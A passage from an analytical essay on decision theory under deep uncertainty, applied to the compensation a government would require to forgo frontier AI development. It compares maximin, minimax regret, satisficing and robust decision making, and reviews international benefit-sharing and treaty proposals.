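| DEVELOP | 3,100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| RESTRAIN | 0 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
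| CRASH PROGRAMME | 6,100 | 0 | 6,100 |

The government now chooses DEVELOP, refusing an offer it would otherwise have accepted, even though it doesn't want the crash programme and the other two options haven't changed. The compensation needed for it to accept has doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, so a government that wanted more money could draw up reckless plans it had no intention of carrying out.

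The choice also depends on whether officials compare the options two at a time or all together. Between the crash programme and DEVELOP, the largest regrets are 3,000 and 4,000, so the crash programme wins. Between the crash programme and RESTRAIN, they are 6,100 and 6,900, so the crash programme wins again. A committee that compares the options in pairs will therefore choose the crash programme whatever order it follows, but a committee that compares all three together will reject it.

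Dominitz and Manski take the set of options as given. They note that people often consider only some of their options, sometimes because they cannot evaluate them all. Leaving out an option that nobody would choose can change the decision under minimax regret, but not under maximin.

### Replies from the axioms

Defenders of minimax regret can answer that every rule for choosing without probabilities has a comparable flaw. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor compared the main rules by the axioms they satisfy. Three of these axioms say that the ranking of existing options should not change when a new option is added, when the same amount is added to every option's payoff in one state of the world, or when a state is listed twice. No rule can satisfy all three along with a few basic conditions, such as preferring an option that is better in every state. Minimax regret violates the first axiom,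 and assigning equal probabilities to the states violates the third.

Maximin fails the test that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the choice. Suppose a rival's breakout turns out to be 2,000 units worse for the country whatever it does, so that DEVELOP yields −2,050 and RESTRAIN −2,200. A government using maximin would switch from restraint to development, even though its choice still affects the outcome in that state by only 150. A government using minimax regret would not change its choice. This seems the right response to harm that the government cannot prevent, and it is an advantage when much of the danger from AI may come from abroad.

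The economist Jörg Stoye, who published several axiomatic studies of minimax regret around 2011, showed that adding an option affects the rule's choice among the others only if the new option would be the best in at least one state. The crash programme meets that condition because it raises the best result in a transformation from 5,000 to 9,000. On this view, the new option is relevant because it shows that ordinary development would also have fallen well short of what the country could have achieved.

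That reply is convincing in medicine, where doctors don't decide which treatments are approved, but less so when a government negotiating a price also decides which of its own programmes count as available. A payer would need to agree on the list of options before discussing the price.

### Gains with no upper limit

If the gains from a transformation have no maximum, neither does the regret from restraint. If the losses from development are limited, no finite payment is then enough to make minimax regret favor restraint. If the losses are also unlimited, both options have infinite regret and the rule cannot rank them.

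Manski's medical examples avoid this problem because outcomes such as survival lie between 0 and 1. He points out that if outcomes can take any value, data alone place no limits on the average result of a treatment that some people did not receive. Even the climate study had to impose a limit. In one of its damage models, warming makes cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia richer without limit, eventually by thousands of times their normal output, while hot countries can lose at most everything they have. Rennels and colleagues capped the benefits at 500% of normal output, whereas some earlier researchers had used 100%.

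Caps of this kind affect regret much more than they affect averages. For the density 1/(2x²), minimax regret requires the same compensation as Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights, which was 499,500 with gains cut off at 1,000,000 and losses at 1,000. Multiplying the larger cut-off by ten adds about 1.15 to the average but raises the compensation about tenfold.

Measuring regret in utility makes it less sensitive to the size of the potential gain. In Jones's logarithmic function, life today is worth 6 and extinction 0. If catastrophe and transformation are the only outcomes considered, a government would restrain AI without payment unless the transformation multiplied consumption by more than about 400. If it multiplied consumption a million-fold, a payer seeking restraint would have to raise the country's consumption about 50-fold, compared with about 370,000-fold under expected utility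 with a 5% risk of extinction. The required payment still grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the transformation's consumption multiple.

If utility has a ceiling, minimax regret can give the opposite answer to the one in the payoff table. When the only possible results are extinction and success, it favours development only if a planner using expected utility would accept an extinction risk above 50%. In Jones's main results, the highest risk such a planner would accept was always well below 50% when risk aversion was 2 or 3, so a government with those preferences would restrain development without payment. It could still choose development if it gave much more weight to the distant future and expected AI to halve the death rate.

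## The case for satisficing and robust decision making

Under minimax regret, the possible regret from restraint is infinite if the gains from AI have no upper limit. A government can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would be good enough and then looking for an option that provides it. Once an outcome passes that level, its exact size no longer affects the choice.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described how people choose the first option that is good enough, which he later named satisficing. He wanted to explain how people decide when they have too little time and information to find the best option. The philosopher David Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants an apple that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and cheaper than three dollars a pound. The shopper looks at one apple after another and buys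 the first that passes every test. There may be a better apple further along the shelf, but finding it isn't worth the time.

### Satisficing in the payoff table

Suppose the government wants at least 50 index units in every state, a modest improvement on today's 0. Without compensation, neither option is good enough, because DEVELOP reaches 50 only in a transformation and RESTRAIN never does. An unconditional transfer of 250 makes RESTRAIN good enough, since the country then has 250 in the first three states and 50 after a rival's breakout. A promise of 50 in the first three states and 250 after a breakout would also work, and it would cost the payer 200 less if no breakout occurs.

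Satisficing divides options into acceptable and unacceptable and does not rank two options that both fail. Sufficient compensation under this rule is therefore the smallest transfer that makes restraint acceptable. If restraint must yield at least s in every state, the smallest unconditional transfer is s + 200, or zero if s is −200 or lower.

Neither extreme payoff from development appears in that formula. Officials who disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible can still agree on 250, whereas removing the catastrophe column raises the price under both maximin and minimax regret. The government also doesn't need to estimate its risk aversion, just as it doesn't under maximin.

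However, the price now depends almost entirely on the standard s. Each unit added to s adds one to the transfer, so a government that wants more money can overstate its standard. A payer who knows the true standard has no reason to offer more than the minimum, since a government that behaves like Simon's shopper will take the first acceptable offer. If the government sets the highest standard that any option can meet in every state, satisficing gives the same answer as maximin.

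### Absolute and relative standards

The standard of 50 stays the same whatever other countries achieve. A government might instead want at least half of what the leading country gets. If the leader gains 5,000 in a transformation, restraint must then yield 2,500 in a transformation too, and an unconditional offer would have to rise from 250 to 2,500. The payer could also make a conditional offer of 2,500 in a transformation, 250 after a breakout and 50 otherwise.

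A government could reasonably use an absolute standard for basic welfare and a relative one for military security. A family's need for food and medicine does not grow when another country becomes richer, but a state that has doubled its wealth may still be unable to defend itself against one that has become a hundred times richer.

Relative standards bring back the problem of gains with no upper limit. Half of an unlimited gain is also unlimited, so no fixed sum is certain to be enough. But a payer can promise half of whatever the leader gains, which nobody has to estimate beforehand. Outsiders can also see the leader's gains, at least roughly, unlike what the country's own systems would have earned. The payer would still have to keep a very expensive promise in a transformed world, where the country holding the promise might have little power to enforce it.

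### How robust decision making works

If a government cannot guarantee its standard in every future its officials can imagine, it can look for the option that meets the standard in as many of them as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this "robust satisficing" and argues that it may be a better aim than maximising utility when nobody can give meaningful probabilities.

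RAND researchers developed robust decision making around 2000 as a procedure for finding such options. Earlier planners had often written two or three detailed stories about the future, while RAND uses computers to generate thousands. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

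Analysts begin by listing four things with the people who will make the decision or be affected by it: the uncertainties they cannot control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that connect policies to results, and the measures of success. They put the relationships into a computer model and test every policy in every future they simulate. They then search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails, a step called scenario discovery, and use those conditions to design better policies, which they test in the same way. Finally, officials see what each policy achieves, where it fails and what it costs, and make the choice themselves.

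A small version of the government's choice shows how this works. Suppose that officials want restraint to yield at least 50 and are uncertain about only two things: whether a rival breaks out, and how much the country would then lose. They generate a large set of futures, half of which contain a breakout, with losses spread evenly from 0 to 400. The average loss in a breakout is 200, as in the payoff table. With an unconditional transfer c between 50 and 450, restraint succeeds in every future without a breakout and in every breakout that costs no more than c − 50. It therefore succeeds in a share of futures equal to

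1/2 + 1/2 × (c − 50)/400.

The table below compares this case with one with fat-tailed breakout losses. In the second case, the smallest loss is 100, and the chance that a breakout causes a loss greater than x is 100/x. Half of all breakouts still cause losses greater than 200.

| Share of futures in which restraint must yield at least 50 | Transfer needed if losses are spread evenly up to 400 | Transfer needed if losses are fat-tailed |
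|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 370 | 550 |
| 99% | 442 | 5,050 |
| 100% | 450 | No finite transfer |

The average fat-tailed loss is infinite, so restraint would have an expected payoff of minus infinity however large the transfer. A government that only needs to succeed in 90% of futures can still name a finite price. This is the method's main attraction when outcomes are extreme, but the price rises steeply as the government tries to cover the last few per cent of futures.

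With a transfer of 250, restraint fails whenever the country loses more than 200 in a breakout. That condition is easy to see here, but a study with dozens of uncertain quantities needs search algorithms to find such patterns. Knowing when restraint fails helps in designing a better contract, in which the payer gives 50 in every future and refunds whatever the country loses in a breakout. Restraint then always yields exactly 50. If losses are spread evenly up to 400, the payer spends an average of 150 across the futures, compared with 450 for an unconditional transfer that never fails.

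Analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, by asking how likely the conditions for failure would have to be before officials should change their minds. A transfer of 250 fails in half of all breakouts. If officials want a 90% chance of success, the transfer is large enough if the chance of a breakout is 20% or less. They then need to judge only whether that chance is above 20%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

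*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early study of this type, in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, using 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the plausible futures. The combination was preferable if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy departed from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

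### The info-gap approach

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a single best guess instead of a large set of futures. Officials then ask how wrong that guess can be before an option stops being good enough. If their best guess for the loss in a breakout is 200, a transfer of 250 leaves no room for error. A transfer of 370 is still good enough if the loss is up to 120 higher than expected, and a transfer of 450 if it is up to 200 higher.

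This approach suits experts who will give a best guess but not a full set of probabilities, which Thorstad says is true of many climate scientists. It spares officials from deciding what share of futures contains a breakout, but they still have to decide how much error to allow for, which the method doesn't specify.

Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, because it guarantees an acceptable result in the worst case within a certain distance of the best guess. Thorstad replies that methods of this kind offer much more than a final rule for choosing, since they also include guidance on building a model, searching for options and deciding when to stop. This is a fair defence of their originality, but it does not help a government whose best guess about frontier AI is so poor that the truth may lie far outside any margin it allowed for.

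### Results from water and climate planning

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. The study began in 2010 and was published in 2012. Its model simulated the river month by month until 2060 in 23,508 futures, which combined different assumptions about streamflow, demand and operating rules. One standard was to keep the water in the Lake Mead reservoir above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

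The existing system was vulnerable if the long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow averaged less than 13 million over an eight-year drought. The planners assembled four packages of measures, such as desalination and water conservation. In the simulations, managers started the next measure only when reservoir levels or recent flows dropped below set points. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected the lake cost roughly $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost about $5 billion.

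No package was good enough in every future. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom concluded that planners who saw a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply would probably need more radical solutions, such as water markets or new technologies. A restraint agreement could use similar triggers, for example by raising payments once a rival's stock of advanced chips passed an agreed level.

In a 2016 study at RAND's graduate school, Edmundo Molina-Perez examined how international payments for technology through the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries pay for climate action, could speed up the spread of clean energy. He combined 12 models of how the climate responds to emissions with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, then tested seven policies, five of which involved cooperation between rich and developing countries. To succeed, a policy had to keep warming below 2°C without exceeding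 a cost limit of 10%.

No single policy met both standards in all futures. When clean technology spread slowly to developing countries, no policy met both under most combinations of the other assumptions. Molina-Perez therefore proposed a sequence that starts with separate carbon taxes and adds other measures as evidence comes in. Separate national subsidies are enough if clean technology spreads to developing countries faster than fossil-fuel technology, but if fossil-fuel technology spreads faster, countries need to share the cost through the fund.

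Molina-Perez, Esquivel-Flores and Zamora-Maldonado (2020), in *Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges*, followed this with a study of 600 futures. These included five discount rates, from 0.1% to 1.5% a year, to represent ethical disagreement about how much weight to give the future. Finding the best version of each policy in each future took 5,400 optimisations and about 54 million simulation runs. Policies without the fund could achieve similar levels of clean energy use to policies with it, so international payments were not always necessary.

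These studies show that the method can handle thousands of futures and produce usable advice, but that the advice depends heavily on the chosen standard. Molina-Perez acknowledged that the 10% cost limit was arbitrary, and a higher limit would have made some of the rejected policies acceptable. *A robust decision-making approach in climate policy design* also used the method, arguing that conventional models are a fragile basis for Britain's plans to reach net zero emissions.

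### Early uses in AI policy

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mainly to prepare for emergencies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and give too little attention to how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if it happened. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

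In a pilot study reported in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) chose four types of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting many versions of the same story, they varied three features within each type, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then asked which of 65 government capabilities would help in each of 28 scenarios.

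The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the capabilities, with at most two raters for each. They compared several rules for setting priorities. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without causing serious harm elsewhere, and another counted only those in which it would decisively change the outcome. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But mobilising institutions would be decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

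If a full study confirmed that most rules favour the same capabilities, governments could start building them before settling their disagreements about risk. The present ratings are too few to establish this, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail.

Neither paper compares developing frontier AI with forgoing it. That comparison would be much harder than the Colorado study, whose planners had an established model of the river and long records of its flow. No such model connects a country's AI policy to the chance of a transformation or a catastrophe. Analysts could include several rival models among the uncertainties, but running many simulations would add little to what officials already knew if the theory behind them were mistaken.

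### Whether counting futures brings back probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad question the claim, often made by supporters of robust decision making, that it avoids unreliable probabilities. They begin with the main reason for seeking robustness, which is that a policy may look best on an official's preferred forecast but disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. A similar complaint applies to maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's criterion, which let one or two extreme forecasts determine the choice.

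The complaint assumes we can meaningfully say that most forecasts count against a policy, which requires deciding how much weight each forecast gets. Martin Starr, whose work in the 1960s inspired robust decision making, explicitly gave equal weight to every possible set of probabilities.

Savage had already objected that such weights combine competing forecasts into a single probability. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and officials think each is equally likely to be right. Their overall estimate is then 20%, which they could use to calculate expected utility.

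Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Weights on forecasts are probabilities only if exactly one forecast is correct. Some philosophers hold that incomplete evidence justifies only incomplete beliefs. If so, the right response to the evidence may be a whole range of forecasts, with no single correct one. The weights would then measure how widely the forecasts support a policy, not how likely each forecast is to be true.

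Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this reply is, partly because researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also fails for the many studies that count possible futures instead of forecasts, since exactly one future will come about. They think the objection is harder to answer in those cases.

The breakout example supports their doubts. Putting a breakout in half of the futures has the same effect as giving it a probability of one-half. If only a fifth of the futures contained a breakout, a transfer of 250 would succeed in 90% of all futures instead of 75%. The share of futures with a breakout matters unless restraint must succeed in every future, which requires a transfer of 450 in both cases.

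Mengesha and colleagues admit that their collection of AI scenarios has the same problem. They give every scenario equal weight, so including more scenarios of one kind gives that kind more influence. Setting explicit weights would require the predictions they wanted to avoid. As an example of the danger, they cite US emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

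Governments should therefore treat the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds as a rough probability estimate. It can still be useful if analysts vary the mix of futures and show how the result changes. This is close to an ordinary sensitivity analysis, and analysts would have to defend the mix as they would any other estimate.

### Why good enough might be better than best

Simon's shopper settles for a good apple because looking for a better one takes time. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this reason does not apply when officials can compare all the options side by side. Starr's own rule was to choose the option that is best on the largest share of forecasts. This rule is robust without being satisficing, so its supporters can ask why anyone should settle for less than the best.

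Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing forecasts to voters. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election, where each voter picks one candidate, because it counts the forecasts under which an option is the best. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where each voter can pick several candidates, because it counts the forecasts under which an option is good enough.

In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If officials then offer two versions of the combined policy with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax wins even though most voters still oppose it. Approval voting avoids this because supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. A government considering restraint could face the same problem if it listed several forms of restraint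 but only one form of development.

This advantage depends on a fixed standard. RAND studies often define good enough as low regret, and regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government requires at least half of what its own best option would yield in a transformation. Restraint must then yield at least 2,500, but adding the crash programme from the discussion of minimax regret, which would yield 9,000, raises the requirement to 4,500. A fixed standard of 50 would stay the same, as would a standard tied to a foreign leader's gains, since the government cannot raise those gains by adding plans to its own list.

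Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important to keep irrelevant options from affecting the choice. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret even though the result would be a catastrophe.

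Mogensen and Thorstad show that approval voting is better than choosing the option that ranks first in the most forecasts, but not that it is the best system. They concede that a method that doesn't use a "good enough" standard may be better still, such as ranking all the options from best to worst under each forecast.

Satisficing also ignores how far an outcome exceeds the standard. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that someone may reasonably sell a house for a good price even if a higher one is available with no extra effort. By the same reasoning, a government that was certain of a transformation could accept 50 instead of 5,000. To avoid such results, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum requirement and then rejecting dominated options.

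If development carries even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, it does not dominate restraint, because restraint is better in that one state. A government that insists on at least 50 in every state would have to choose restraint and receive 50, although development would almost certainly yield 5,000. Critics of maximin object to the same kind of result. The government could relax its standard to let an option fail in a small share of futures, but it would then be relying on a probability.

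A relaxed standard also has the problem of treating all failures alike. Falling short by 1 unit counts the same as losing 1,000, and the futures in which a policy is allowed to fail could include human extinction. In the breakout example with evenly spread losses, a transfer of 370 fails in 10% of futures but never leaves the country below −30. With fat-tailed losses, a transfer of 550 also fails in 10% of futures, but the country's potential loss has no limit. A government could address this with two standards, such as at least 50 in 90% of futures and at least −200 in all of them. If losses have no limit, however, only a promise to refund them could meet the second standard.

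### A method for institutions

Thorstad also defends these methods as procedures for making decisions, and this defence does not depend on whether good enough is better than best. Philosophers distinguish between what makes a decision right and the procedure people should follow to reach it. Someone might think that the right actions are those with the highest expected utility but still advise parents to act out of love, because a parent who calculated the expected utility of every kindness would damage the family. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an institution may reach better decisions through robust decision making than by trying to calculate expected utility directly.

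Under deep uncertainty, a detailed probability model can cost more than an institution can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one. Simple methods can also be more accurate when data are scarce, because a complicated model may fit accidental patterns. Thorstad's example is the planners who had to decide how high to build London's flood defences for the next century. They risked flooding if they built too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built too high. The available climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional analysis with newer methods for deep uncertainty.

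Thorstad thinks Simon's original form of satisficing suits individuals better than governments. A shopper can easily decide what counts as a good apple, but a large group may struggle to agree on a standard or even on what to measure. Institutions also face higher stakes and have the staff and computers for a longer analysis. Robust decision making uses these resources and gives people with different aims a structured way to discuss those aims.

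If robust decision making is only a useful procedure, its supporters need evidence that it leads to good decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody has yet observed the long-run results of policies chosen this way. Studies have instead looked at how people use and perceive the method. Thorstad's argument gives a government good reason to try using robust decision making to find weak points in a restraint agreement. It gives much less support for accepting or refusing an offer solely because of the percentage of simulated futures in which restraint succeeds.

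### Maximising the average above a floor

A government can set a floor and then choose the option with the highest average outcome among those that meet it. In experiments that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found that people often prefer this kind of compromise. They asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which income they would receive, as in Rawls's thought experiment. The groups could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed floor, or the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. The researchers then assigned incomes at random and paid the participants accordingly. Most groups chose the average with a floor, and very few chose to maximise the lowest income.

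In the payoff table, with equal probabilities for the four states, the price under this rule depends heavily on the floor.

| Floor that an option must meet in every state | Sufficient compensation |
|---|---:|
| −1,000 or lower | 1,042.5 |
| Above −1,000, up to −200 | 0 |
| 0 | 200 |
| 50 | 250 |

If the floor is −1,000 or lower, both options meet it and the government compares their averages. If the floor is slightly higher, development fails to meet it, so the government chooses restraint without payment. Above −200, restraint also falls short unless the government is paid enough to make up the difference. Raising the floor from −1,000 to −999 therefore cuts the payment needed for restraint from 1,042.5 to zero, which is hard to justify when nobody can estimate the loss from a catastrophe that precisely.

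The experiments involved small payments, and no participant risked losing everything, so they are weak evidence about what citizens would choose when extinction is possible. They do suggest that many people want protection against very bad outcomes but still care about the average. A government that shared this view would still need probabilities to calculate the average whenever more than one option met the floor.

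## What compensation is enough under each rule

With the original payoff table, the compensation needed for restraint ranges from zero under maximin to 2,100 index units under Hurwicz's criterion. The first column of figures below lists the unconditional transfers given in the discussion of each rule. The second shows the transfers when the payoff from a transformation is multiplied by ten, to 50,000, and the third shows them when the loss from a catastrophe is multiplied by ten, to 10,000.

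| Rule | Payoff table unchanged | Transformation worth 50,000 | Catastrophe costing 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing (at least 50 in every state) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Robust decision making (at least 50 in 90% of futures) | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Equal probabilities | 1,042.5 | 12,292.5 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 2,000 | 24,500 | 0 |
| Hurwicz's criterion (equal weights) | 2,100 | 24,600 | 0 |

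The larger transformation doesn't change the compensation required under the first three rules, because those amounts don't depend on the payoff from development in that state. Each extra unit of that payoff raises the required compensation by a quarter of a unit under equal probabilities, and by half a unit under minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. Two governments that agree on every figure in the enlarged table can therefore require compensation that differs by 24,600 units.

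If the catastrophe is ten times as large, the three rules that required the most compensation require none, while satisficing and robust decision making still require 250 and 370. Those two amounts are what it takes to make restraint good enough, and a larger catastrophe from development doesn't improve the outcome of restraint. Persuading a satisficing government that AI is far more dangerous than it had thought therefore doesn't reduce the payment it requires.

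Changing the decision rule can alter the compensation a government requires as much as a drastic change in its forecast. Suppose a government maximises expected utility, counts index units as utility, and divides the probability of no transformation equally among the other three states. If it raises its estimate of the chance of a transformation from 10% to 50%, the compensation it requires rises from 251 to about 2,362. If a transformation is worth 50,000, the same revision raises the compensation from 4,751 to about 24,862. A government using maximin would restrain without compensation in all four cases. Anyone offering compensation may therefore learn more by finding out how officials decide than by arguing with them about the odds.

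The compensation required also depends on choices within each rule. If the leading country gains 50,000, a satisficing government that wants half of that gain needs 25,000, which is more than any amount in the table. If utility has a ceiling, the compensation required under expected utility hardly rises with the size of the potential gain.

### Payments that count under one rule and not another

A payer can replace part of an unconditional transfer with a promise to pay in only one state. How much this saves depends on the rule. The next table shows the unconditional transfer still needed after each of two such promises. It shows maximin with the catastrophe ruled out, because otherwise maximin requires no compensation even without a promise.

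| Rule | No other promise | 150 promised after a breakout | 1,000 promised in a transformation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximin, catastrophe ruled out | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Satisficing | 250 | 100 | 250 |
| Robust decision making | 370 | 220 | 370 |
| Equal probabilities | 1,042.5 | 1,005 | 792.5 |
| Minimax regret | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Hurwicz's criterion | 2,100 | 2,025 | 1,600 |

Under maximin, only help after a rival's breakout or attack has any value, because restraint does worst in those cases. A satisficing government values that help only as part of a guaranteed minimum, and it still needs a payoff of at least 50 in every other state. Under minimax regret, the useful promise is a claim on the gains from a transformation. Robust decision making favours terms that change with events, such as compensation for whatever the country loses in a breakout, since a fixed sum is too large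 in some futures and too small in others.

A claim on the gains has to be very large if it is the only payment. In a transformation, it must pay 4,000 under minimax regret, 4,170 under equal probabilities and 4,200 under Hurwicz's criterion. A payer who doesn't know which of these rules a government uses could promise 4,200 and satisfy all three, but that is 84% of what the country gave up. If a transformation is worth 50,000, the share rises to about 98%.

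The effect of penalties also depends on the decision rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for attracting countries to a treaty. Under one proposal, an international body would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would lower the payoff from DEVELOP instead of raising the payoff from RESTRAIN. If exclusion lowered a country's payoff from DEVELOP by 1,000 in every state of the world, the compensation it needs to choose RESTRAIN would fall by 1,000 under equal probabilities, minimax regret or Hurwicz's criterion. It wouldn't fall under satisficing or robust decision making, so a threat couldn't replace payment for a government that uses either rule.

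### Help after a breakout

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of what states could offer one another. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI (computing power, skilled people, data and training methods), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Much of the report concerns poorer countries that might otherwise miss the benefits, but it also considers making a share conditional on joining a safety agreement.

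After a breakout, a country that held back would probably need capability more than money, which favours compensating it with access or resources. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, and note that the United States already gives other governments, including China's, data that help prevent satellite collisions. They also warn that sharing may be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, as it does after a breakout. If the country that owes compensation has just been overtaken by a rival, it will want its chips for itself. If it is the country that broke out, it is able to help but has less reason to.

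How far a recipient can rely on help depends on its form. A provider can adjust or withdraw cloud computing at any time, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around it could end up more vulnerable after losing it than it was before. This is a serious defect for a government using maximin, because losing access could push the worst payoff from restraint below −200.

Handing over chips in advance removes the payer's power to switch them off, but the recipient could then use them to restart development. In some models of competition that Dennis and colleagues cite, sharing technology can also draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, because it raises that state's chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible solution, AI chips with a built-in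 processor that can prove how they have been used and limit their future use. One configuration would at first allow only approved uses of existing models and permit more over time. A country could then hold the chips without being able to train a frontier system. The states involved would have to trust a design that doesn't yet exist in a secure form, and a single software flaw might unlock large numbers of chips at once.

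### A claim on the gains

Financial proceeds suit a government that uses minimax regret if they grow with AI's success. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Under a multilateral "AI Growth Bond", a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Both would pay most if AI transformed the economy, and little or nothing if its gains were modest.

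The payer could certainly afford the compensation in that state, but it is less clear that it would pay. OpenAI began with a cap on its investors' returns, with anything above it going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reporting that the company planned to drop this structure to attract investors. The cap had not yet produced any windfall to distribute. Shares that the recipient already holds are safer than a pledge of future donations, although the country where the companies operate could still tax or seize them.

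Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to listing what countries would get in return for restraint. Under its proposal, a US-led group of countries would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population.

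That stake is small for any one country. Suppose 190 countries qualify and the country in the payoff table has 1% of their combined population. It would own about 0.08% of the project. The project would have to pay out about 5.2 million units for the equity alone to yield the 4,000 that minimax regret requires. That is roughly a thousand times what the country could have gained by developing AI itself. Access and trade might be worth far more than the shares. Forethought offers its figures only as a first guess.

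The timing is a bigger problem because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A country that had held back would therefore renegotiate its claim just as the claim became valuable, and from a much weaker position. Its good standing would also depend on votes that need a two-thirds majority. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any of these decisions, including one to restore a country's standing.

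### A guaranteed minimum

A satisficing government needs a payment that arrives even if AI produces smaller gains than expected, so shares in AI companies are a poor fit and cash is better. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients can spend cash on anything and may prefer it to goods or services of equal cost. Access to AI systems is a weaker guarantee, since about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection.

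Rich countries can afford modest sums today, but they have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. The payments might also have to continue for decades, which is longer than most governments can bind their successors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) envisages a postponement that could last that long. A payer could reduce the risk that payments stop by putting the money into a fund at the start. The larger sum due after a breakout would be harder to set aside, because nobody knows how large the loss would be.

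### Terms that adjust to events

Robust decision making suits agreements with built-in revisions, and Finke examines how to write them. He assumes that signatories would cap the computing power developers may use to train a model, and would raise the cap in steps as conditions are met. He recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. He would also let signatories withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

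The right to withdraw is a form of compensation. If leaving let the country rebuild its programme in time to cut its loss in a breakout from 200 to 50, the right would be worth as much as the promise of 150 in the second table. It would reduce the compensation needed by 150 under satisficing and not at all under minimax regret. But a country that had gone years without a frontier programme might not be able to rebuild one within Finke's four months' notice. That notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

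Adjustable terms also give the parties more to dispute. For example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work to meet the formal condition for raising the cap, whether or not the danger has passed. A payer that must pay more when a rival advances would have a similar motive to deny the advance.

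Several proposals combine different kinds of payment. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) pairs redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A mixed offer costs more than one designed for a single rule, but it makes sense for a payer who has to deal with many governments and doesn't know which rule each one uses.

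### Bargaining between governments with different rules

The payer also has a decision rule, which determines the most it will offer. Suppose a neighbouring power would lose 3,000 if the country's AI programme ended in catastrophe. The neighbour also has its own AI systems, which it considers safe and which would bring it 10,000 in a transformation, whatever the country does. In the other two states of the world, it neither gains nor loses.

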